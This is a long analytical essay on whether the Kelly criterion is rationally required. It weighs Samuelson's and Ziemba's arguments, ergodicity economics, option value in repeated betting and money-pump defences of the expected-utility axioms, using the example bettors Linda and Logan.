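The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that Kelly bettors almost always win in the end, but denied that this gives everyone a reason to bet as they do. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he considered people whose utility is proportional to a power of their wealth. For any power, the Kelly strategy is the wrong choice however long the series is, and it never becomes a good approximation to the right one. In the 60% game, for instance, someone whose utility is the square root of her wealth should stake 38% in every round, and someone whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth should stake 10%. Neither has a reason to move towards the Kelly stake of 20% just because many rounds remain.

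In letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor who defended Kelly betting, Samuelson illustrated this with three investors (Ziemba, 2016, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*). In each period, they can invest in a stock that is equally likely to turn a dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Tom, who has square-root utility, invests everything. Dick, who has log utility, invests half. Harriet, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, invests two ninths.

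Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to invest half of her wealth each period, as he does. Each period of her own plan was as good for her as a certain gain of 11%, but each period of his is only as good as keeping all her money in cash. Switching is therefore as bad for her as losing 10% of her wealth every period. Over ten periods, her own plan is worth a certain $2.87 to her for each dollar she started with, while Dick's is worth $1. Copying Dick would also be as bad for Tom as losing 10% per period. Yet if all three keep to their own plans, the probability that Dick is richer than Tom or Harriet approaches one as the number of periods grows.

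Samuelson made the point again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He granted that the log bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but said that he acts on his own tastes for risk. In an earlier article, *Risk and Uncertainty*, he warned that a virtually certain gain is still not completely certain, and that the improbable loss may be very large. "Almost always richer" leaves out these rare losses, which matter most to Harriet, and the rare enormous wins, which matter most to Linda.

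Ross (1999) notes that the long-run result led some writers to suggest that any other strategy would be irrational, but that Samuelson thought the result too weak to support that conclusion. I think Samuelson was right. The result shows that Linda will almost certainly end up poorer than Logan, which she already knew.

### Ziemba's answer

Ziemba concedes most of Samuelson's mathematics. He agrees that the Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only for people with log utility, and says that its supporters never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that the strategy can go badly wrong. In one simulation, a player starts with 1,000 units of money and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Ziemba compares full Kelly stakes with stakes half that size, over 1,000 runs each.

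| Result after 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 18 | 145 |
| Median | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

One full Kelly player lost more than 98% of her money even with 700 favourable bets. Ziemba thinks the large gains make the strategy extremely valuable for many investors, provided they know the risk and reduce their stakes when they want more security. This advice is useful to people who want roughly what he describes, but it doesn't show that others should want it. He also says that expected wealth is higher with the Kelly strategy, which is true compared with more cautious strategies but false compared with Linda's.

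His stronger argument comes from the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, the Kelly investor eventually becomes and stays richer than an investor who sticks to a different mix with lower expected log growth. Markowitz says this surely counts as doing better in the long run, but doesn't imply that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should choose the Kelly mix. He also points out that Samuelson is right if investors care about their final wealth and continue to value it in the same way as the game gets longer, whereas the Kelly strategy becomes optimal in the long run if they care about the rate of growth they achieve. Linda cares about final wealth, so a critic who judges her by her growth rate has given her a different utility function.

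Ziemba describes betting more than the Kelly stake as dominated, because it brings more risk and less growth. But Linda's large stakes are not dominated in the way a bet on tails is, because no smaller stake is better by her own preferences.

Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) try to settle the dispute in *A resource theory of gambling*. They work out how a gambler with a limited number of rounds should bet to have the best chance of reaching a given rate of return. More ambitious targets require riskier strategies, and the strategies for different targets match those of people with different degrees of risk aversion. The Kelly strategy is one of them. The result connects the two sides' mathematics, but the gambler still has to choose a target or an attitude to risk.

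### Does the case for Kelly betting assume log utility?

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that most arguments for Kelly betting either fail or depend on the assumption that the bettor has something like log utility. One popular argument is that a player should plan for the typical outcome. The essay tests this with a game in which a player starts with $100, bets on 100 flips of a fair coin, and gets back three times her stake on each heads. If she stakes half her money each time, heads doubles it and tails halves it. With 50 heads, the typical outcome, she ends up where she started, so someone planning only for that outcome would see no point in playing this way.

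But 51 heads would leave her with $400 and 49 with $25, and both results are almost as likely as 50. The average of the two is $212.50. As the number of flips grows, the proportion of heads gets closer to half, but the number of heads can be further from half the number of flips. Each head in place of a tail multiplies her money by four, so someone who cares about average wealth cannot ignore these deviations.

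A defender of Kelly betting could recommend maximising the median instead. According to the essay, this would be a terrible rule in general, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The rule would favour accepting a 49% chance of death for a slightly better result the rest of the time. Maximising a lower percentile protects against more disasters, but makes the rule insensitive to very good outcomes.

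According to the essay, Kelly betting appeals to people because they find Logan's bets sensible and Linda's crazy, and can infer that their own preferences are closer to his. This seems to me the best use of the comparison. A reader who is horrified by Linda's bets has good evidence that he doesn't have linear utility, but the comparison gives Linda no such evidence because the bets don't horrify her.

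One argument in the essay does not assume log utility. People often enjoy being richer than others, and the essay repeats a claim that no strategy can beat Kelly's more than half the time. The claim is too strong for short games. In a single round of the 60% game, someone who stakes 21% finishes ahead of Logan whenever they win, which is 60% of the time. Over a long series the Kelly bettor has the advantage, so someone who mainly wants to beat everyone else has a reason to bet like Logan, but Linda does not have that aim.

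### Averaging over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have been using the wrong average. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he points out that Pascal and Fermat introduced expected values to settle a moral question about fairness, not to advise gamblers. A gambler lives through one series of bets, so Peters thinks she should care about how her wealth grows over time, and that an average over everything that might have happened to her can be misleading. His approach is known as ergodicity economics, where a quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its average over possible outcomes.

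In a standard example, a fair coin increases a player's wealth by 50% if it lands heads and reduces it by 40% if it lands tails. Her average wealth rises by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so she typically loses about 5% per toss. If she starts with £100 and must play 100 tosses, her average result is about £13,150 and her median is 52p.

According to Peters, the right utility function depends on how wealth changes. If each gamble adds or subtracts a fixed sum, maximising average wealth also maximises growth over time, so linear utility is appropriate. If each gamble multiplies wealth, log utility is appropriate. Logan's function would then be correct for a game in which losses reduce what he can stake later, whatever his tastes. Linda's defence relies on the freedom to choose any utility function. Peters objected in an earlier paper,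 *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, that this freedom "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour".

### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people adjust to the type of gamble as Peters's theory predicts. They analysed the choices of 18 people, none of them experts in finance or mathematics, who each gambled on two days. Participants received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) at the start of each day, then watched a series of images that changed their money and learned what each of the nine images did. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied the money by between about a half and about two.

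In the second part of each day, participants made 312 choices between pairs of gambles. Each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images, and participants did not see the results as they went along. At the end of the day the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to the participant's money.

Meder and colleagues estimated each person's risk aversion on a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means log utility. The most likely values were about 0.15 on the adding day and 1.15 on the multiplying day. The average increase was 1.001, almost exactly the 1 that the theory predicts, and every participant became more risk-averse on the multiplying day. The results fit the theory less well for the 25 choices per day on which linear and log utility rank the gambles differently. Participants chose the gamble with the higher expected log utility 72% of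 the time on the multiplying day and 49% of the time on the adding day, so they showed no clear preference for the linear option on the adding day.

The shift is large for such a small group, and it counts against the view that each person has one fixed curve. But a simpler habit could also produce it. The images were evenly spaced in kroner on the adding day and on a logarithmic scale on the multiplying day. A participant who ranked the nine images from worst to best and compared average ranks would look like Linda on the adding day and Logan on the multiplying day, without having thought about growth. Meder and colleagues limit their conclusion to money within the game, and say that other laboratories need to repeat the experiment.

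Even if people do adapt their bets in this way, that would show what they want or how they choose, not that Linda is making a mistake when she chooses differently.

### The critics of ergodicity economics

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, which appeared in the same journal as his article. Erasmus School of Economics, where Wakker and Wang work, announced that they had shown his work to be "entirely based on elementary misunderstandings". Toda (2023) complains in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* that the approach has produced few testable implications and so cannot be falsified. This complaint is hard to accept as it stands, because the theory predicted an increase of 1 in the Copenhagen experiment and could have been wrong.

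*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* raises an objection that matters more for Linda. A player's wealth can keep growing without limit, so it has no stable average over time. Peters must therefore average something else, such as the rate at which wealth grows from one round to the next, and choosing that rate comes very close to taking a logarithm without justifying it. He must also decide how to treat a single choice as part of a repeated game, which is easy for coin tosses but not for a decision about whom to marry.

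The best size for a bet depends on how one measures long-term growth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average log growth by how much log growth varies. In the game that Linda and Logan play, which offers a 60% chance of doubling one's stake, the best choice by this measure is not to bet at all. Someone who thinks that betting 20% is right and betting nothing is too timid needs a reason to prefer one measure to the other, and that reason will probably be a view about how much risk is worth taking.

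Peters does show that a person who wants steady growth can go badly wrong by maximising average wealth. The same applies to people who build machines. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) considers software agents that learn by trial and error to maximise their expected reward. In a version of the game with gains of 50% and losses of 40%, agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to bet only part of their wealth, but still ended up with less than they started with. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes training agents on a mixture of expected reward and growth over time. If a designer wanted growth but trained an agent to maximise expected reward, the designer chose the wrong target, but the agent did not reason badly by pursuing it well.

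### Losing ground to other agents

Someone might still argue that a utility function is defective if agents who have it lose out to agents who don't. This argument would apply to Logan too, because he pays for insurance. Suppose he owns £100 and has a 10% chance of losing £50 of it in a fire. His average loss is £5, but he would pay up to £6.70 to remove the risk. Linda would sell him a policy for anything over £5, as long as she had the money to pay a claim. If they make many such deals, Logan will on average lose money to Linda.

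The insurance market seems to favour Linda. The betting game can favour either player, although it seems to favour Logan. Suppose a thousand Lindas and a thousand Logans each start with £1 and play separately. After ten rounds, about six of the Lindas still have money, with £1,024 each, and on average the Lindas hold about 80% of all the money. After twenty rounds, there is a 96% chance that all the Lindas are bankrupt. But if the Lindas pooled their winnings after each round and shared them out again, their losses would largely cancel out, and their total money would grow by about 20% per round, while the Logans' would grow by about 4%.

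*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* reports that, in a more explicitly evolutionary model, Kelly bettors appear to come to dominate markets only sometimes. Which agents do best therefore depends on how long the process lasts, whether they share their risks and what their competitors do. It would be odd if the rationality of Linda's utility function depended on whether she was in a pool.

Competition can explain why most of the bettors we meet are not like Linda, but that doesn't show she has made a mistake. A person who gives half her income to strangers will also fall behind people who invest theirs, and few would call her irrational for that reason alone. If Logan values the logarithm of his own funds and doesn't care what share of the world's money he has, a falling share is not in itself a loss to him. It could still hurt him indirectly, for instance if richer agents outbid him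 for the bets he wants to make. He would then have a reason to consider his share when planning, and overlooking it could be a mistake.

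## Telling a missing value from a failure to plan ahead

Logan bets with the same money that he values, so a loss can also prevent him from making later bets. This matters most for the bet that left him with a penny. A stranger staked £20.55 against 99p of Logan's £1, and Logan had a 60% chance of winning. With his money counted in pence, the bet raised his expected utility from 4.6052 to 4.6053, so he accepted.

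The stranger can construct such a bet for any sum above a penny. If Logan has *x* pence, he is indifferent between keeping them and taking a 60% chance of *x*^(5/3) pence and a single penny otherwise, because 0.6 × ln(*x*^(5/3)) equals ln(*x*). He will therefore accept the bet if the stranger promises slightly more than *x*^(5/3) pence. After one win Logan has £21.55, after two about £3,595, after three about £18 million and after four about £27 trillion. He has only a 13% chance of winning four times, so the stranger will probably never have to pay the £27 trillion. Once Logan loses, he has only a penny, which he can't split.

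### Two explanations of the penny

LessWrong readers who discussed this puzzle disagreed about what had gone wrong. One pointed out that Logan's utility function, the logarithm of his funds, has no term for option value, which here means the value of having enough money left to bet again. People dislike being left without options, so they would want such a term, and this reader thought they would have to add it explicitly. On this view, Logan correctly valued ending up with a penny, and neither he nor Linda made a mistake.

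Another reader thought Logan had played badly, because a competent agent with log utility would notice that pennies are indivisible, "think more than one move ahead" and refuse the bet. If that is right, Logan doesn't need an extra term, because his existing aim gives him a reason to avoid getting stuck.

*Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes cases where each choice in a series seems to serve an agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. We can't tell whether Logan's bets are such a case, because the puzzle leaves open when he counts his money and what other bets he will get.

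### Utility and value

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* has a simple example of how later opportunities change what money is worth. A traveller needs $5 for the bus and cares about nothing else, so having $5 or more has a utility of 1 and having less has a utility of 0. Someone at the bus stop offers her a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin. If she has $2.50, the offer raises its value to her from 0 to 0.5, because she now has an even chance of catching the bus.

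Her utility function is the same as before, since $2.50 still doesn't buy a ticket. The offer changed her value function, which gives the expected utility of being in a situation and following the best plan from there. Economists also call it the derived or indirect utility function, as in *Investing for the Short and the Long Term*.

Both functions assign numbers to sums of money, so people easily confuse them. The reader who noticed the missing term called the logarithm Logan's "value function". But if the logarithm measures how good it is to finish with a certain sum, it gives the value of that sum only when the betting is over. While bets remain, its value also depends on what Logan can do with it.

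An agent can compute a value function by backward induction, working from the last round to the first. When no rounds remain, the value of a sum is its utility. With one round left, the value of a sum is the highest expected utility that any available stake offers. With two rounds left, the agent again looks for the best stake, but scores the results of its bet by the one-round values it has just computed. In general, the value of holding *x* with *n* rounds left, *V*ₙ(*x*), is the highest expected value of *V*ₙ₋₁(*y*) that any available bet offers, where *y* is the sum the agent holds after the bet and *V*₀ is its utility function.

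A sophisticated agent also predicts what it will choose later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* assumes that rational agents plan this way. Linda and Logan can predict their choices easily because what they want doesn't change during the evening.

In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Baker began by thinking that someone with linear utility should bet cautiously early in a long game, because early losses reduce what she can stake later, and boldly only near the end. Baker gave this up after working through the backward induction with two other people. In the last round of the 60% game, Linda does best by staking everything, which turns each pound into £1.20 on average. Each pound she holds before that round is therefore worth £1.20 to her, however many she has. In the round before, she faces the same problem with every figure 20% larger, so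 she stakes everything there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So planning ahead, even over the whole game, doesn't change any of her bets.

### Logan looks ahead

Now suppose that one ordinary round of the 60% game will follow the stranger's offer, that Logan can choose his stake in it, and that he wants to maximise the expected logarithm of his money at the end of the evening. If he has £1 or £21.55 when the round begins, he will stake a fifth of it, which adds 0.0201 to his expected utility. If he has a penny, he will have to sit the round out.

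So £1 is now worth 4.6052 + 0.0201, or 4.6253, to him, and £21.55 is worth 7.6957. A penny is still worth 0. Accepting the stranger's bet gives him 0.6 × 7.6957, or about 4.617, and declining gives him about 4.625, so he declines. His utility function is still the plain logarithm, with no term for being able to bet again.

A later opportunity worth less than a full round of the 60% game would be enough to change his mind. The stranger's bet is worth only 0.00016 more to him than keeping his pound, and it has a 40% chance of leaving him unable to take the later opportunity. He should decline the bet if that opportunity is worth more than about 0.0004 to him, which is the value of a guaranteed 0.04% increase in his money.

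If he expects more rounds, the stranger has to offer more. The table ignores the need to round stakes to whole pennies.

| Ordinary rounds still to come | Certain final sum that is as good as having £1 now | Total Logan must have after a win to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1.00 | £21.54 |
| 1 | £1.02 | £21.84 |
| 10 | £1.22 | £24.64 |
| 100 | £7.49 | £82.47 |
| 1,000 | £556 million | £14.6 million |

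With 100 rounds to come, he would turn down the stranger's bet unless a win left him with about £82. An onlooker who knew only that he had log utility would have expected £21.55 to be enough, and might have concluded that he placed special value on staying in the game.

Businesses calculate option value in the same way. *Option value an introductory guide* takes an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in which a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that immediately starts making one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now. From next year they will sell for either $300 or $100 for ever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected profit in today's money is $600. If it waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, it loses this year's sale, but its expected profit is $773. Being able to wait is therefore worth $173,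 even though the firm cares only about profit and places no value on having a choice for its own sake.

A firm that can wait shouldn't always do so. If the factory cost only $800, building at once would bring in $1,400 on average and waiting would bring in $1,273. Similarly, Logan's later rounds give him a reason to refuse the stranger, but a large enough prize outweighs it.

### Nothing worth waiting for

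Planning ahead protects Logan only if he would regret missing something later. In the original story, the stranger makes all the offers and keeps each one barely acceptable. The second offer, for example, raises Logan's expected utility only in the seventh decimal place, so he gives up almost nothing by risking his chance to take it.

Suppose Logan knows there will be ten such offers and works backwards from the tenth. He finds the tenth barely worth taking, so reaching it adds hardly anything to the value of his money, and the same is true of each earlier offer. He could turn down the first offer and wait for another, but if he turns them all down he ends with £1, which is worse by his own standards than accepting one of them. If he plans perfectly, he will therefore accept, knowing that if he takes all ten he has a 99.4% chance of finishing with a penny.

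This assumes that the offers eventually stop. If he accepted every offer in an endless series, he would be certain to end up with a penny, and he would do better to stop after any win. The problem would then be his plan, which never reaches a payout, as in Linda's endless game.

So the reader who said that a competent Logan would refuse was right about only some evenings. The reader who said that Logan's function had no term for continuing was correct, but mistakenly assumed that he would need one to care about continuing.

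### When one step is enough

Logan staked 20% in each round of the 60% game without considering later rounds, and he did no worse for it. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, found that investors can plan one step at a time like this without loss only if their utility function is logarithmic or a power function, such as the square root. He called such functions myopic.

The result applies to bets that scale with wealth, so that someone with twice as much money can stake twice as much and win or lose twice as much. Each round then multiplies Logan's money by a factor that depends on the share he stakes and whether he wins. His final wealth is his starting wealth times all of these factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each stake affects only its own term in the sum, and he can choose each one without considering the others.

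Logan's value function is therefore ln(*x*) plus a constant, which is 2.01 when 100 rounds of the 60% game remain. Being able to continue is worth a lot to him, but it is worth the same whether he has £1 or £1 million, so the constant cancels out whenever he compares two stakes.

The same thing happens in far more complicated markets. *On Utility Maximization under Multivariate Fake Stationary Affine Volterra Models* (2026) splits the value function of an investor with log utility into the logarithm of her present wealth and a term that doesn't depend on her wealth. According to *Consumption-investment under alternative stochastic-integral conventions* (2026), an investor with log utility who also spends money over time can choose her portfolio by looking only at current investment opportunities.

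If a player has power utility, each later round multiplies the value of her money by the same factor, however much she has. With square-root utility, for example, each remaining round of the 60% game makes any sum she holds worth about 2% more to her. The best stake stays the same, because multiplying the value of every option by the same number doesn't change their order. Linear utility is also a power function, with a power of one, so Linda's backward induction led her to the same bets she would have made without it.

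But the multiplier has to be the same after a win as after a loss. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that if the result of one bet is evidence about the next, only log utility permits planning one bet at a time. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning the first round, and her chance in the second is 60% if she won the first and 50% if she lost it. With square-root utility, she should stake 40% in the first round instead of her usual 38%, because money is worth more to her after a win, when the next bet is also in her favour. Logan should still stake 20%. His prospects are also better after a win, but his stake doesn't affect his chance of winning.

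*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* describes its author's hope that almost any cautious person with many bets ahead would come to value money roughly as Logan does, which would have been a good argument for Kelly betting. Mossin's result was therefore a disappointment. A player whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth has a value function of exactly the same shape however many rounds of the 60% game remain, so a long series doesn't move her towards Logan's stake. The essay's author accepts that this might still be true for some narrower class of utility functions, but knows of no reason to expect it.

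Mossin's result fails if there is a smallest coin, because bets can't be scaled down indefinitely. Logan can stake a fifth of £1 but not a fifth of a penny. With 100 rounds to come, the constant in his value function is about 2 if he has £1 and zero if he has a penny, so it doesn't cancel out when he compares keeping £1 with taking a bet that could leave him with a penny.

If Logan could split pennies, he would be right to take the stranger's bet however many ordinary rounds followed. A loss would leave him with only a penny, but he could keep staking a fifth of his money, and over 100 rounds the penny would typically grow to about 7p. Because he can't stake less than a penny, a loss would leave him stuck, which gives him a reason to consider the later rounds before he bets.

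Looking ahead can also make him bolder. Suppose he has 2p and there is one round left. If he stakes a penny, he has a 60% chance of 3p and a 40% chance of 1p. That gamble is worth 0.659 to him and keeping his 2p is worth 0.693, so he keeps it. He also keeps it if there are six rounds left. But if there are seven or more, he should stake a penny, because 3p is enough to start building up his funds again and he has time to benefit.

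### Three versions of Logan

Whether Logan made a mistake by accepting the 99p bet depends on his aim. If he cares about the logarithm of his money at the end of the evening, and he accepted the bet because he didn't think about the ordinary round he knew would follow, he made a planning error. By his own standards, he settled for 4.617 when he could have had 4.625.

He might instead care only about the logarithm of his money right after the stranger's bet. That would be an odd thing to want, but if he does want it, the ordinary round is irrelevant to him and accepting is correct. A critic who tells him to think ahead is telling him to care about a later date. If his aim shifts to the next bet once this one is over, his plans may change over time. That raises a question about consistency but doesn't make today's choice an error.

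Or he might care about both his money at the end of the evening and having a bet open to him. Suppose he counts it as a small bonus, worth as much as a 1% increase in his money, if someone is offering another bet and he has enough to take it without risking his last penny. This bonus belongs in his utility function because he wants the open bet in addition to money. If the bonus were worth as much to him as doubling his money, he would take the stranger's bet only if a win left him with more than £34.20, even if he knew that he would turn down every later bet.

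All three versions of Logan accept the 99p bet if nothing comes after it, but we can tell them apart by changing what comes next. In the last row of the table, the later bet is a fair coin toss at even money. Logan would never take it, because he is risk-averse and it offers no profit on average.

| What follows the stranger's offer | Cares about money at the end | Cares about money after this bet | Also likes having a bet open |
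|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| One round of the 60% game | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| One fair coin toss at even money | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

This test assumes that each of them plans well. Someone who accepts the bet just before a round of the 60% game may care only about the next few minutes, or he may have failed to think ahead. We could find out more by charging him to enter the later round. A Logan who cares about the end of the evening should be willing to pay almost 2p of his pound to get in, since the round is as good for him as a 2% increase in his money. If he pays a penny for his place and then takes a bet with a 40% chance of leaving him unable to play, it is hard to believe he didn't care about the later round.

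Linda's aim must also specify when her money is counted, even though she values every pound equally whichever date she uses. Suppose someone offers to lend her £1 today if she pays back £2 in a week. If she counts the money she has tonight, she accepts. If she counts what she will have after repaying the loan, she should accept only if she can play at least four rounds of the 60% game before the week is up, because four rounds turn £1 into £2.07 on average and three turn it into only £1.73.

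### Wanting to have options

Economists have studied people who like to keep their options open since Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Kreps considered someone who chooses a set of options and later picks one of them, as a diner chooses a restaurant and then a dish. If the diner knows she will order fish, a restaurant that serves fish and steak is no better for her than one that serves only fish. Kreps allowed a diner to prefer the restaurant with both dishes to a restaurant with only one of them, whichever dish that is. He called this a preference for flexibility, and required only that she never consider a set of options worse than a part of that set.

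He then proved that if such preferences meet certain conditions, the diner chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Suppose she is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or for steak, and the dish she is in the mood for is worth 3 to her and the other 1. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 2 on average. If the menu has both, she can decide when she gets there and is sure of 3, so having both is worth an extra 1.

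Her preference for flexibility therefore looks like a taste for having options, but it may just be good planning by someone who cares only about her dinner. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* notes that such a preference can come from uncertainty about what one will want or from valuing freedom of choice in itself. An onlooker who knows only which restaurant she picked can't tell which of these explains her choice.

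What a diner orders can help show whether she lacks a value or failed to plan ahead. Ahn and Sarver combine people's choices between menus with their later choices from the menu, and work out when the two are consistent. If a diner insists on having both dishes available and then orders each about half the time, she probably foresaw her own changes of mood. If she sees no point in having steak on the menu but often orders it when it is there, she overlooked something about herself. An observer can identify this planning error from her choices without criticising her taste in food.

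Logan has no doubts about his future tastes, so Kreps's explanation doesn't apply to him. If he pays to keep open a coin toss that he is certain he will never take, he must value having the option for its own sake. The usual approach in economics doesn't allow for this. As Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Freedom counts*, it ranks a set of options by the best one in it, so an extra option has value only if it leads to a better choice.

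Anyone who adds a term for open options has to decide which options count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that three plausible conditions on comparing freedom of choice lead to simply counting the options. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, object that someone with ten ways of walking to work may have less real choice than someone who can either walk or cycle. They also think that someone who can already walk to work gains no freedom from being able to hop there on one leg. They propose a measure that ignores any option worse than another in every respect, and that people can adjust to reflect how much they value variety compared with having one very good option.

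If Logan judged his options only by how many he had, he would pay to have a hundred terrible bets available. Many people would find that silly, but they would be objecting to what he wants, since he could plan perfectly and still want it.

### A donor who wouldn't bet everything

In a Twitter thread, a donor gave a reason for caution that depends on option value. He imagined having $100,000 and one chance at the bet that wins only 10% of the time but pays 10,000 times the stake. Logan would stake about $10,000. The donor said he would stake about $50,000 because he planned to give his winnings away. The world's problems cost trillions of dollars to solve, so a second $500 million would do nearly as much good as the first, which made his utility close to linear.

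Linda would have bet all $100,000. The donor explained why he wouldn't: "if you bet $100k and lose, you can never bet again." He added that he might later find ways to do good that required some money to start with. He was thinking about what the money could do later, like the Logan who counts his money at the end of the evening. Nothing he said suggests that he enjoyed having bets available.

But Linda would also like to bet again, and she stakes everything in every round, so losing the chance to bet isn't enough of a reason for someone with linear utility. The donor has a good enough reason only if each of the last 50,000 dollars would do far more good after a loss than a dollar added to a fortune. This could be true if, for example, a promising charity would close without that sum.

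He should hold back $50,000 only if, after losing the bet, he could do as much good with it as with about $55 million. Holding it back means giving up a 10% chance of a further $500 million, which is worth about $50 million on average, and the money he keeps makes a difference mainly if he loses, which happens 90% of the time. Even a second chance at the same bet wouldn't be reason enough to keep the money if he could stake no more than $50,000 on it, since that chance would be worth only $50 million on average.

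Someone who worked through the same bet for a donor to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, first suggested staking between $40,000 and $100,000. After checking how slowly the benefits of extra donations would decline, they suggested staking all the money instead.

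## Checking whether the preferences are consistent

Planning ahead doesn't help an agent whose preferences conflict. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea would rather have a different drink whichever one she gets. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rule out such conflicts. If Linda or Logan broke one of them, a critic could object to that without criticising how they value money.

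### The four axioms

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

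Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This is easier to violate than it looks. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book that defends all four axioms, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

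The continuity axiom applies when A is better than B and B is better than C. The agent must then prefer some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and prefer B to some other gamble between A and C. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on the axioms, uses $50, $40 and dying today as the three outcomes. An agent that prefers $50 to $40 should accept some tiny risk of death for the larger sum. People accept such a risk whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. Logan breaks this axiom if he could end up with nothing.

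Independence requires that an agent's preference between two options stays the same when both carry the same chance of being replaced by some third thing. In an example from the same essay, a correct bet on heads pays $10,000 and a correct bet on tails pays $100. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will cancel the game and send the player a book instead. She would get the book whichever side she had chosen, so the chance of cancellation gives her no reason to switch from heads to tails.

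Linda and Logan satisfy all four axioms as long as each gamble has a finite number of possible outcomes and Logan is sure to keep at least a penny.

### Making a cycle pay

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank lowers her pay only a little. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays much more. The dean charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full one. She ends up with her original offer and $60 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable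 to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

If she knew the dean's plan, she could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards from the third swap. She would accept that swap, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $60 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant professorship. She would therefore pay $20 for the first swap, refuse the second, and have a contract she prefers to the original.

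But the dean can change the order of his offers. First he offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship for nothing, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship for nothing. She knows that she would accept the last offer, so at the second offer she would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. She pays the $20, although she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing three times. If her preferences had been transitive, with the full professorship at the top, she would have refused all three offers.

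She might try to escape by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to that, a policy called resolute choice. Gustafsson considers six versions and rejects them all. If she still prefers the assistant post when the last offer comes, refusing it goes against her current preference. If she has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants the post, she has conceded that the original ones were a problem.

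She could also say that she cares about not being exploited, and would therefore rather have the associate post than pay for something she could have kept. Gustafsson thinks that caring about this for its own sake is irrational, since she already knows that she will not end up with the full professorship without paying. This is the weakest part of the defence, because it restricts what an agent may care about, and the argument was supposed to require only consistency.

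Few deans behave like this, but Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force an agent into such a loss. Otherwise the same preferences could be rational in one person and irrational in another who had the bad luck to meet such a dean.

Baumann (2022) defends some cyclic preferences anyway in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He hardly notices a $2 difference, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But he notices a $4 difference, and he doesn't like saltimbocca enough to pay that much more for it, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because he cannot have better preferences given how price and quality matter to him, but that someone who cares only about taste would be irrational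 to have cyclic preferences among three fruits.

Baumann explains how a sensible person can come to have cyclic preferences, which makes Fred easier to sympathise with. But the dean's second scheme works on him whatever caused the cycle.

### When means frustrate ends

Arif Ahmed thinks a charge of irrationality should give the accused a reason to change that she herself can recognise. In *Rational choice*, he counts an agent's choices as rational if, in every possible series of decisions, they lead only to outcomes she would have been willing to pick directly from everything available at the start.

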